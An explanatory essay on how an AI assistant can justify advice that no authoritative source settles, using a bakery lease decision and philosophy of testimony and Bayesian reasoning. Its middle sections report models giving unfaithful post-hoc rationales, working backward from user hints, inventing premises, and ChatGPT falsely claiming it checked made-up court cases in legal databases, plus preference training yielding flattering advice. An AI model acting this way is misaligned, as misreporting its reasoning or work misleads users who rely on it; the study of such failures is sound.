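# How AI assistants should justify recommendations when no authoritative source exists

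## Recommendations that no source settles

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice as well as facts. Often they want advice on something that no trusted source has settled, such as a forecast, a personal decision, a problem nobody has faced before or a dispute among experts. The assistant can still make a recommendation and offer a justification, such as a citation, a set of reasons, a confidence figure or a test the user could run. These give the user different grounds for trust, and some are more helpful than others for telling a right recommendation from a wrong one.

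Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed a random sample of conversations with Claude and found that about 6% asked for personal guidance of the "Should I…?" kind (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these. In a UK trial with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who discussed such matters with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025).

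Suppose a bakery owner asks an assistant whether to sign a five-year lease on a second shop, and the assistant recommends signing. That recommendation depends on facts, a forecast and a value judgment. The owner can look up the facts, since the rent is in the draft lease and the local council may have a footfall count, meaning the number of people who walk past each day. No document contains the shop's sales for the next five years, so somebody has to infer them from the footfall, the first shop's takings, the competition across the road and a guess about whether the nearby offices will stay full. Even if everyone agreed on the odds, the owner would still have to decide whether a second income is worth the risk of losing both shops, which depends on the owner's savings, family and willingness to take on more work.

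The economist Frank Knight described the difficulty of such a sales forecast in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which separates three kinds of probability. The chance of rolling a six follows from general principles. The chance that a building burns down comes from counting fires across many similar buildings. The third kind, which Knight called an estimate, has "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do calculations with whatever is measurable, but the case is too nearly unique to get the odds from a table of similar cases. Knight did concede that nothing is absolutely unique. The bakery owner could learn something from a survival rate for second shops, but not much about this shop on this street. Knight also noticed that people in the manufacturer's position both form an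 estimate and judge how far to rely on it.

An authoritative source is one that answers the question asked and that the user has good independent reason to trust on it. A national table of shop closures may be trustworthy but still not answer the owner's question. The letting agent's sales projection does answer it, but the agent earns a commission if the owner signs. The assistant's own word doesn't count as an independent reason. If the assistant calls an unknown consultancy's report reliable, the owner has no more reason to trust the report than to trust the assistant.

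### Why a source may be missing

Some questions have no authoritative source because nobody has studied them, and some of these never will be studied. For example, doctors look for reversible causes when a patient has a dangerous rhythm in the heart's lower chambers. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, think it highly unlikely that anyone will ever run a randomised trial to confirm this practice, presumably because few would agree to leave half the patients uninvestigated. Research can still answer questions that have gone unstudied only for lack of money or attention.

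Sometimes studies exist but are too few or too weak to rely on. The panel behind a German guideline on a fungal lung infection in intensive care, *Diagnosis and treatment of invasive pulmonary aspergillosis*, searched the literature systematically. It found so few randomised trials or comparable studies that it generally could not grade the evidence, and it classed its recommendations as expert opinion. Until better studies exist, a panel can at least word its advice to match the strength of the evidence. *The Semmelweis Framework* recommends that where the studies had no comparison group, panels should generally write "consider" and label the evidence as non-comparative.

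Sources can also conflict. Researchers who study language models have published nearly opposite findings on whether the reasoning a model writes out produces its answer or merely comes after it, so citing one side doesn't settle the question. More research can usually resolve this kind of dispute, often by showing what the earlier studies did differently.

Some questions have no answer yet because they depend on future events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, presents four scenarios for AI progress through 2030 that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, developed. They range from stagnation to acceleration, and only time will show which one comes true. The bakery's future sales are also unknown, and the landlord wants a signature before anyone can know them.

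Neither time nor research will produce a source that settles a question of values. In the experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with no one. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. Participants could look up what a donation buys, but not how much of their own money they should give up for it. A bakery owner can't look up how much risk to take on, either.

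The assistant may also have found something new, such as a software flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. No catalogue lists a newly found flaw, but an engineer can often confirm it by triggering it and watching the program fail. The lack of a source may then matter for only a few hours, though other discoveries take far longer to confirm.

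The lease question has several of these gaps. Probably nobody has studied that street, the sales haven't happened yet, and how to weigh the tradeoffs depends on the owner's values. Waiting a year would improve the sales forecast but wouldn't help the owner weigh the tradeoffs.

### How far expert opinion fills the gaps in medicine

Gaps like these are common even in fields with very large literatures. Gomes and colleagues reviewed 76 guidelines, containing nearly 11,000 recommendations, that the main European and American heart societies published between January 2013 and September 2024. They found that 14.1% of the recommendations had level A evidence, which requires several randomised trials or one large one, and 46.0% had level C, which they equate with expert opinion. Level C applied to about half of the European society's recommendations and just over a third of the American societies'.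 The overall shares hardly changed over those twelve years, even though cardiologists ran many trials.

The 46% is best read as an upper limit on the share of recommendations that rest on expert opinion alone, because the European definition of level C also covers small studies, retrospective studies and registries. *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy management* reproduces that definition in its review of guidelines for one heart-muscle disease. Some level C recommendations could also be rated higher without a new trial. Gomes and colleagues point to a stroke-risk score that the 2024 European guideline on atrial fibrillation supports at level C, although an analysis of UK national data could have justified level B or higher.

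Guidelines also grade how firmly the panel recommends something, on a separate scale, and 48.9% of the recommendations were in the strongest class. Since 14.1% had level A evidence, at least a third of all the recommendations must have been in the strongest class without the best evidence. That can be reasonable. For example, looking for reversible causes of a dangerous heart rhythm is sensible with or without a trial. But readers cannot infer the quality of the evidence from the firmness of the wording.

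A level C recommendation may still be an authoritative source for a patient, who has good reason to trust a panel of cardiologists about hearts. If the patient checks what the recommendation is based on, they will find the panel's judgement. Some panels state this openly. For the *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on visual impairment in stroke*, experts voted on what to advise where evidence was insufficient, and they told readers not to regard the results as evidence-based recommendations.

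### Four grounds for trust

An assistant without such a panel can give the bakery owner four grounds for trusting its advice. The first is its word, which philosophers call testimony, where the owner believes the sales forecast because the assistant made it. The second is sources for the parts of the advice that have them, such as the lease and the footfall count. The third is an argument whose premises and inferences the owner can judge. The fourth is a test of the advice that the owner can carry out, such as running a weekend stall outside the empty shop before signing.

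What the assistant offers matters because the user decides what to act on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a random group access to a GPT-4 business adviser that answered each question with several suggestions. They detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing poorly beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while strong performers may have gained more than 15%. Weak and strong performers appeared to ask similar questions and get similar advice. The difference in their results seems to come from which suggestions they put into practice. One of the weaker performers, a milk seller, followed a suggestion to branch out into yogurt, which didn't sell.

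These are subgroup results with an older model, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight. The pattern still counts against the view that giving reasons is enough. The researchers had instructed the adviser to explain the benefits of every suggestion, but the explanations apparently did not help the weaker owners choose well.

Users respond to the quality of a justification, at least when the difference is large enough to notice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad. But a wrong answer is harder for users to recognize when its justification looks good, and language models can easily produce such answers.

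### How a language model produces an answer and a rationale

A language model is a large neural network, made of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next word. Post-training then rewards some outputs over others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one method that rewards the answers people prefer and another, used for subjects such as mathematics and coding, that rewards answers that can pass a test of correctness. Nobody can test a five-year sales forecast for correctness on the day the model writes it, so training for that kind of advice has to rely more on what people like to read.

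To answer the bakery owner, the model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the question, any documents the system has fetched, and everything it has written so far. It produces the rationale, the written reasons that accompany the answer, in the same way. If "sign the lease" comes first, the reasons after it continue a text that already recommends signing. A model can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line.

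The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle that shows how a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then justified each line, explaining, for example, that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in coffee. A second model, which wrote out its reasoning before answering (a "chain of thought"), considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. The sugar-cube explanation is fluent and complete, and someone who hadn't thought of coffee beans might well accept it.

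Even when a model's answer is right, its rationale may not describe how it got there. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. They also found that, on a hard problem, it worked backwards from an answer the user had hinted at to find steps that would lead there. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they may have missed other paths.

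Writing the reasons before the answer ought to help, since the answer can then depend on them, but as mentioned earlier, sources disagree about whether it does. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted small open models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar test in which fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning went on. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. In Datta and colleagues' tests, the answer almost never changed when the model had to pick a tool from a fixed set, and it stayed the same throughout in about half of the multiple-choice questions. None of their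 tasks resembles a lease decision, so it is unclear which pattern the bakery owner should expect.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer on most tasks from its internal state just before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered that state, which often flipped the answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model either made up false premises or stated true premises and drew a conclusion they did not support. The bakery owner can catch a made-up rent by checking the lease. A sales forecast that doesn't follow from correct rent and footfall figures is much harder to catch, because there is no document to compare it with.

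## Testimony as a ground for trust

Suppose the letting agent tells the bakery owner by phone that the street is busy on Saturdays. If the owner believes this only because the agent said it, the owner is relying on testimony. Hearing the crowd in the background would also give the owner evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Testimony differs from argument, though the two are often mixed. If an assistant recommends signing because second shops in similar towns usually break even within two years, the owner can judge whether that is a good reason to sign. But without a source, the two-year figure is itself testimony.

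### Whether a hearer needs evidence about the speaker

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that we trust witnesses because we have found from experience that people's reports usually match the facts. His successors are called reductionists because they reduce trust in testimony to evidence from perception, memory and inference. They think a hearer needs positive grounds for believing that a speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and that this disposition is strongest in children, before experience restrains it. Anti-reductionists such as C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge think a hearer may trust by default and needs evidence only when there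 is reason for doubt.

The best argument for default trust is that nobody has enough evidence to do without it. Most people can confirm their date of birth only through relatives and records, which are also testimony. Someone who believed only speakers whose reliability they had personally checked would know almost nothing about history, distant countries or their own infancy.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests how a reductionist could reply. A child's first conversations are mostly about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see the object and see that the speaker is looking at it, so even a small child may gather good evidence that people tend to talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman makes this suggestion tentatively, and argues that evidence about the speaker matters whichever side is right. If you sit in a parked car with your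 eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you may have good reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An anti-reductionist can accept this, because the blindfold is a reason for doubt.

Neither side gives the bakery owner much reason to trust an assistant's forecast without further support. The child's evidence is about people who can see the cat. Richard Foley, another defender of default trust, bases it partly on other people's similarity to oneself, and a language model arrives at its claims very differently from a person. Burge's broader principle covers anything intelligible that is presented as true, which might include an assistant's output. But Burge allows stronger reasons to override the default, and the owner has one, since nobody has yet seen the shop's sales.

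### Hardwig on depending on experts

John Hardwig argued in two papers, from 1985 and 1991, that laypeople must often believe experts without having the experts' reasons. A patient can learn from a doctor what is wrong, usually without knowing all the evidence, being able to judge how strongly it supports the diagnosis, or having heard the objections other doctors might raise. Hardwig concluded that such trust is at least partly blind. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) points out that scientists who write a paper together typically can't replicate each other's work.

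Goldman agrees that the patient lacks the doctor's reasons but denies that the trust has to be blind. The patient may know something about the doctor that suggests those reasons are good, such as that the doctor has treated the patient's family successfully for years.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman's test case is a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. Default trust doesn't help, because the novice can't believe both. The novice also has no opinions about the subject that are reliable enough to decide between them.

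Some of what the experts say will be esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, while other statements are exoteric and the novice can check them. Whether a statement is esoteric depends on who is considering it and when. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer could say whether that is right, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe could check by looking at the sky.

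Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments can help a novice in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion, and so no longer needs the expert's authority. This is hard when judging the premises takes specialist knowledge. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice treats the expert's performance in the debate as a sign of expertise. Suppose one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Even a novice who can't judge the answers can notice this difference. The best explanation may be that the first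 expert knows more, which would make that expert's conclusion more likely to be right. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

### The five kinds of evidence applied to an AI assistant

Indirect justification works only if people who argue well about a subject tend to know more about it. Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, doubts that this holds even for humans, because a quack may raise objections and answer questions as readily as a real expert. Counting only good objections and correct answers would fix the problem, but a novice would need expertise to identify them.

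The link between a plausible style and knowledge is weaker still for a language model. Magnus (2025) explains in *On trusting chatbots* that people who can talk like physicists have usually picked up some physics, so their style is some evidence of knowledge. A language model learns to write in the style of experts whether or not what it writes is true. Post-training may weaken the link further, since it partly rewards answers that people like. The bakery owner can also ask an assistant to argue for signing and then against it, and will probably get two fluent cases, at least one of which supports the wrong decision.

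**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim that signing is the right decision, and let X and Y stand for two advisers each recommending it. The strength of their combined evidence is a likelihood ratio, which says how much more often both would recommend signing when it is right than when it is wrong:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

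The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing, even if Y doesn't copy X every time.

Agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one assistant recommends signing 80% of the leases that would turn out well and 40% of those that would turn out badly. Its recommendation to sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise an owner's probability that the lease will turn out well from 50% to 67%. If a second, equally accurate assistant also recommends signing, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the ratio rises to 4 and the probability to 80%. But if the second assistant agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong,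 the ratio rises to only 2.4 and the probability to about 71%.

Assistants from different companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so they probably share many mistakes. Magnus argues, without measuring the effect, that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once. How much a second assistant adds will depend on how often both are wrong on the same question. Asking the same assistant to check itself can do harm. Magnus cites the lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

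Disagreement between assistants is more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong. It should make the owner less confident in either.

Grundmann considers agreement among human experts the best evidence available, provided the experts are reliable and reach their views independently. But laypeople have to know who the experts are before they can count how many agree. Grundmann proposes starting with the members of the scientific community, because science selects people through training, competition and criticism. No comparable institution yet selects AI assistants, although independent organisations do test them.

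**Credentials.** Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods and knows the basic facts. A credential is useful because it supports trust on questions the exam didn't cover. An accountant who passed probably understands a bakery's accounts, even if the exam never mentioned bakeries. An AI assistant that passes the same exam may not have the same range of abilities. Magnus notes that a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and that developers keep changing the model. A test of last year's version may not describe the current one. A person's credentials can also stop being a reliable guide. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

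**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A source's interests are one of the easier things for a novice to check, and an assistant may have an advantage over the letting agent here because it earns no commission on the lease. Its developer does benefit from satisfied users, though, and training on people's preferences can lead the assistant to give advice that people enjoy hearing. An owner who sounds excited about the second shop should bear this in mind. Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect. If every major developer trains on user approval, switching assistants won't remove the bias.

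Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because claims the novice can't check at first can become checkable later. Before a repair, the owner can't tell which part of the oven has failed, but afterwards anyone can see whether the oven works. An assistant whose repair advice has repeatedly worked has earned some trust about ovens.

It is less clear how far that trust should extend. Magnus describes asking ChatGPT about inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, and getting fairly good answers, then terrible ones about a closely related but obscure thesis. A human source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the user's does, so checking their answers on familiar topics gives the user some evidence about their reliability on unfamiliar ones. Magnus argues that this inference often fails for chatbots. The example comes from a 2023 model, and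 current assistants would probably do better on that question, but the worry remains wherever users can check only the easy cases. The bakery owner could check an assistant's arithmetic and its summary of the lease without learning much about the quality of its sales forecasts. Measured track records on the same kind of forecast would be better evidence.

### Levy's objection

Levy argues in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* that novices can't apply Goldman's criteria in the cases where they most need help. One criterion is agreement among experts. Climate sceptics can accept that most climate scientists disagree with them but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which only someone who knows the field well can judge. Track records raise similar problems. A driver can tell that new brake pads work but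 not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts couldn't agree, even afterwards, on whether COVID lockdowns had done more good than harm.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on questions outside their own field. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts does something similar and is at least as unreliable. In Levy's view, people who use Goldman's criteria are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust its guests. This works well only for people who already trust the right institutions. Levy therefore favours making reliable sources easier to recognise, much as merchants developed trade associations when they could no longer rely on knowing their customers.

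The objection is strongest for long-running public disputes, where well-funded people may be trying to confuse novices. Levy suggests that if track records could settle such disputes, people would already have used them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new assistant or a new question, because nobody has had time to use the evidence. Levy also grants that track records can help when success is easy to see, as with a repaired car. So the owner may still be able to check an assistant's oven advice. The objection is much stronger against judging an assistant's market analysis by how expert it sounds.

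Levy's account also suggests how trust in assistants might spread. A user who trusts a company's search engine may come to trust its chatbot, first to correct spelling and then to give business advice, such as a sales forecast. Each step feels natural, but none gives the user evidence that the forecast is accurate.

### Whether an assistant testifies at all

The discussion so far assumes that the assistant is a speaker whose word the owner might take, which many philosophers deny. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only persons can testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. The third assumption goes back to Annette Baier's observation that people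 can betray us, whereas objects can only disappoint us. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can learn train times from them.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that speakers must "stand behind" their words to testify, and that a machine can't do so because no one can hold it responsible for what it does. An agent who lies about the footfall, for example, risks a lawsuit and a ruined reputation, which gives the owner some reason to believe the agent. The assistant risks neither, although its developer might.

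If an assistant doesn't testify, it may be an instrument. People trust a thermometer because its readings have matched known temperatures, not because they think it is sincere. On this view, an unsourced recommendation deserves as much weight as the assistant's accuracy on similar questions can support, however warm or confident its tone. If nobody has compared the assistant's forecasts for small shops with the shops' later sales, its forecast for the bakery is a reading from an untested instrument.

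However, people don't treat assistants like thermometers. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between a mere source of information and an informant, whom we can challenge and hold to standards. Users treat chatbots as informants when they argue with them, accept their corrections and get annoyed by evasive answers. Petruzella concludes that we owe chatbots' claims a fair evaluation, but not that we should believe them. The evidence is mostly everyday observation, and it shows how people behave, not whether they are right to. When an assistant tells the bakery owner "You're right, I was mistaken", it may have found an error or may just have given way. An owner who treats it as an informant should ask what the error was before counting the retraction as evidence.

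Freiman takes a middle position by proposing a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that makes a claim, that a system generates and delivers without another human directly involved, and that comes across to the hearer like a human's words. The category describes how people form beliefs from what assistants say, without attributing intentions to the assistants. Freiman, for example, reports changing a view on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT. But output that meets these conditions doesn't necessarily give the owner a good reason to sign or not, because a program that picked "sign" or "don't sign" at random and read it out in a humanlike voice would meet all three.

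If Rico Hauswald's work on artificial epistemic authorities succeeds, it would support a stronger kind of reliance. Grundmann defines an epistemic authority as someone whose judgment a layperson adopts regardless of any other relevant reasons the layperson has. A patient who trusts a doctor in this way accepts the diagnosis without averaging it with a hunch. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even highly accurate AI systems have genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by arguing that AI could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

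In one of Grundmann's examples, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew instantly answers any mathematical question Max passes on. Max's answers are nearly always right, yet he is no expert, because he can't do the mathematics himself. That hardly matters to someone who just wants the answer. An assistant that repeats what reliable sources agree on is in Max's position, and it can be worth believing for the same reason. On the lease, however, the assistant has no such source. Nobody knows the shop's future sales, so the forecast can be no better than the assistant's own ability to infer them, and nobody has established how well it can forecast bakery sales. Treating it as an authority would also mean setting aside what the owner knows about the business. The owner has a better case for treating the forecast as one piece of evidence among several. Advice on how much risk to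 take raises the separate question of moral testimony, because it isn't a forecast.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on the social epistemology of AI, criticises Freiman and Hauswald for revising concepts while leaving the practical questions unanswered. It proposes modelling assistants as human testifiers without claiming that they are. The owner could then use Goldman's five kinds of evidence, as long as they notice where the comparison with people fails.

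Magnus thinks the usual ways of judging testimony mostly fail with chatbots. People judge a claim by the authority of its source, its plausibility and its style, and by checking the source on familiar topics and comparing it with other sources. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have authority, because it has a model of how people talk and no independent model of the world. Users can reject a chatbot's absurd claims, but plausibility doesn't make its other claims more reliable, since the chatbot doesn't mark the difference between a guess and a report.

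The argument about authority is weaker now than when Magnus made it. Current assistants can look things up and run programs, and developers can train them on tasks where a test decides whether the answer is right. This connects their output to the facts in a way that learning from text alone doesn't guarantee, but it helps with only some questions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between the constraint a model inherits from past human corrections and a live route by which a new fact can expose an error and lead to its repair. An assistant that searches the web has such a route for this year's footfall count, but not yet for the next five years' sales.

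In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at an AI developer, leave aside whether AI systems have beliefs. They would make trust conditional on the systems showing competence, opening their claims to refutation and behaving with intellectual virtues. For the lease, an assistant could open its forecast to refutation by saying which early results would show it to be wrong, such as weekly takings below a stated figure by the end of the first spring. The owner would see these results only after signing, too late to leave the lease unless it had a break clause.

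Magnus says that a user who wants a quick answer should often consult something more trustworthy than a chatbot. That is sensible for a date or a court case, but there may be nothing more trustworthy to consult about the bakery's sales. An owner who won't take the assistant's word can still ask for its reasons.

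## Argument as a ground for trust

When an assistant gives a bakery owner reasons for signing a lease, the owner can judge those reasons instead of judging the assistant. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, made the strong claim that argument "screens off" authority, meaning that once you fully understand the argument for a claim, the credentials of the person who made it hardly matter.

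### Screening off

Yudkowsky imagines that Arthur hears two surprising statements about rocks, one from a famous geologist and the other from a teenage delinquent. With nothing else to go on, Arthur should believe the geologist. But if both speakers then give full technical arguments that Arthur can follow, the arguments are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has a slight advantage at most. If a speaker's argument depends on several leaps of faith, and Arthur believes it is the best one the speaker has, learning that the speaker is a physicist shouldn't make Arthur much more confident in the claim.

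One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the claim in question. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change it, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

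Yudkowsky thinks authority works like the night. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who see those arguments come to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists. Someone who already has the argument doesn't need the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky accepts that this is never quite true in practice. The hearer has to understand the argument, and judging a single step may take intuitions from thirty years of work. Good experts are also more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though not enough to outweigh algebra showing that Jaynes made a mistake. On global warming, Yudkowsky thinks laypeople who try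 to weigh the many different observations themselves will do even worse than those who try to work out which authority to trust.

The economist Robin Hanson also objected in the comments that experts rarely give their full technical case to people who can follow it, and that the arguments they do give are often only a small part of what convinced them. An accountant who advises against the lease may have watched dozens of second shops fail and mention only the rent. The accountant's opinion is then evidence beyond the stated argument. Suppose a good argument has raised the probability of a claim to 82%, and that experts, drawing on their unstated evidence, endorse 95% of the true claims with such arguments but only 60% of the false ones. An expert's endorsement would then raise the probability to 88%. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's description but thought people usually give authority too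 much weight when they can partly judge the arguments for themselves.

### Why a novice still needs authority

Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts, can't judge most of their arguments directly. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. A good argument exists for 90% of true claims and for 20% of false ones, since good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. Experts endorse 95% of the good arguments they see and 10% of the bad ones. The novice finds 80% of good arguments and 60% of bad ones convincing. Once the quality of the argument is fixed, the novice's reaction is independent of the expert's.

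If the claim is true, the chance that the novice finds the argument convincing is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 78%. If it is false, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 64%. A convinced novice should therefore put the probability of the claim at 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.64), or about 55%.

Suppose an expert also endorses the argument. If the claim is true, the chance of both reactions is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 69%. If the claim is false, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 20%. The probability that the claim is true rises to 0.69 / 0.89, or about 78%. If the novice could see whether the argument was good, the probability would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the expert's endorsement would add nothing.

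| What the novice knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The argument seems convincing | 55% |
| An expert endorses the argument | 76% |
| The argument seems convincing and an expert endorses it | 78% |
| The argument seems convincing but an expert doesn't endorse it | 17% |
| The argument really is good, whatever the expert thinks | 82% |

The novice's own judgement adds only two percentage points to the expert's. A novice who feels convinced when the expert doesn't should usually conclude that the claim is false.

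The bakery owner can't rely on an expert's judgement in this way, because nobody can so reliably pick out good arguments about sales on one street over the next five years. But the owner may be able to get better at judging them. If the owner were convinced by only 10% of bad arguments instead of 60%, finding an argument convincing would raise the probability to 75% without any expert, and an expert's endorsement would add only about six percentage points. An assistant can help by arguing from things the owner knows well. The owner is more likely to notice a mistake in an argument about the first shop's takings than in one about retail trends.

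### What it is worth to find an answer convincing

The likelihood ratio for finding an answer's reasons convincing is the share of right answers whose reasons convince you, divided by the share of wrong answers whose reasons do. If the reasons convince you, your new odds that the answer is right should be your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose an assistant's recommendations are right half the time, and it gives convincing reasons for 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A right recommendation is then three times as likely as a wrong one to come with convincing reasons. Hearing such reasons should move the odds that a recommendation is right from even to 3 to 1, and the owner's belief from 50% to 75%. If the assistant instead gives convincing reasons for 80% of its wrong recommendations, the ratio is only 1.125 and belief should rise to just 53%, though the owner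 may feel equally convinced in both cases.

Making the assistant more persuasive would help little in the second case. Even if every right answer came with convincing reasons, the owner's belief should rise only to 56%. Reducing the share of wrong answers that come with convincing reasons from 80% to 30% would bring it back to 75%. Unconvincing reasons would be more informative, since they should lower the owner's belief from 50% to 33%, but the owner would seldom see any.

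The owner can't work out the ratio from a single piece of advice, however carefully written. Someone has to test people on questions with known answers and count how often right and wrong answers convince them.

### Combining the source with the content

Most advice mixes an argument with facts that the hearer takes on trust. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to combine the two. In their model, whether a source reports some evidence depends on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable:

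P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same sum for a false claim gives the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false. Dividing the chance of hearing it if the claim is true by this number gives a single likelihood ratio that covers both the message and the source.

Suppose the letting agent shows the owner a survey that found the street is busy. A genuine survey would find this for 90% of busy streets and 10% of quiet ones. If the owner trusted the agent completely, the survey would raise the probability that the street is busy from 50% to 90%. But the owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent would produce such a survey whether the street was busy or quiet. The chance of being shown this survey is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 94% for a busy street and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 46% for a quiet one, so the probability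 that the street is busy rises only to 67%. If genuine surveys were never wrong, the probability would still rise only to 71%.

Hahn and colleagues describe this as a levelling out. As evidence from a fully reliable source gets stronger, the hearer comes close to certainty, but evidence from a partly reliable source can change beliefs only up to a limit. The same limit applies to facts an assistant gives without a source. If the owner suspects that the assistant made up a survey of 200 shops, a survey of 2,000 won't be much more persuasive. A link to the survey would help more, because the owner could check that it exists.

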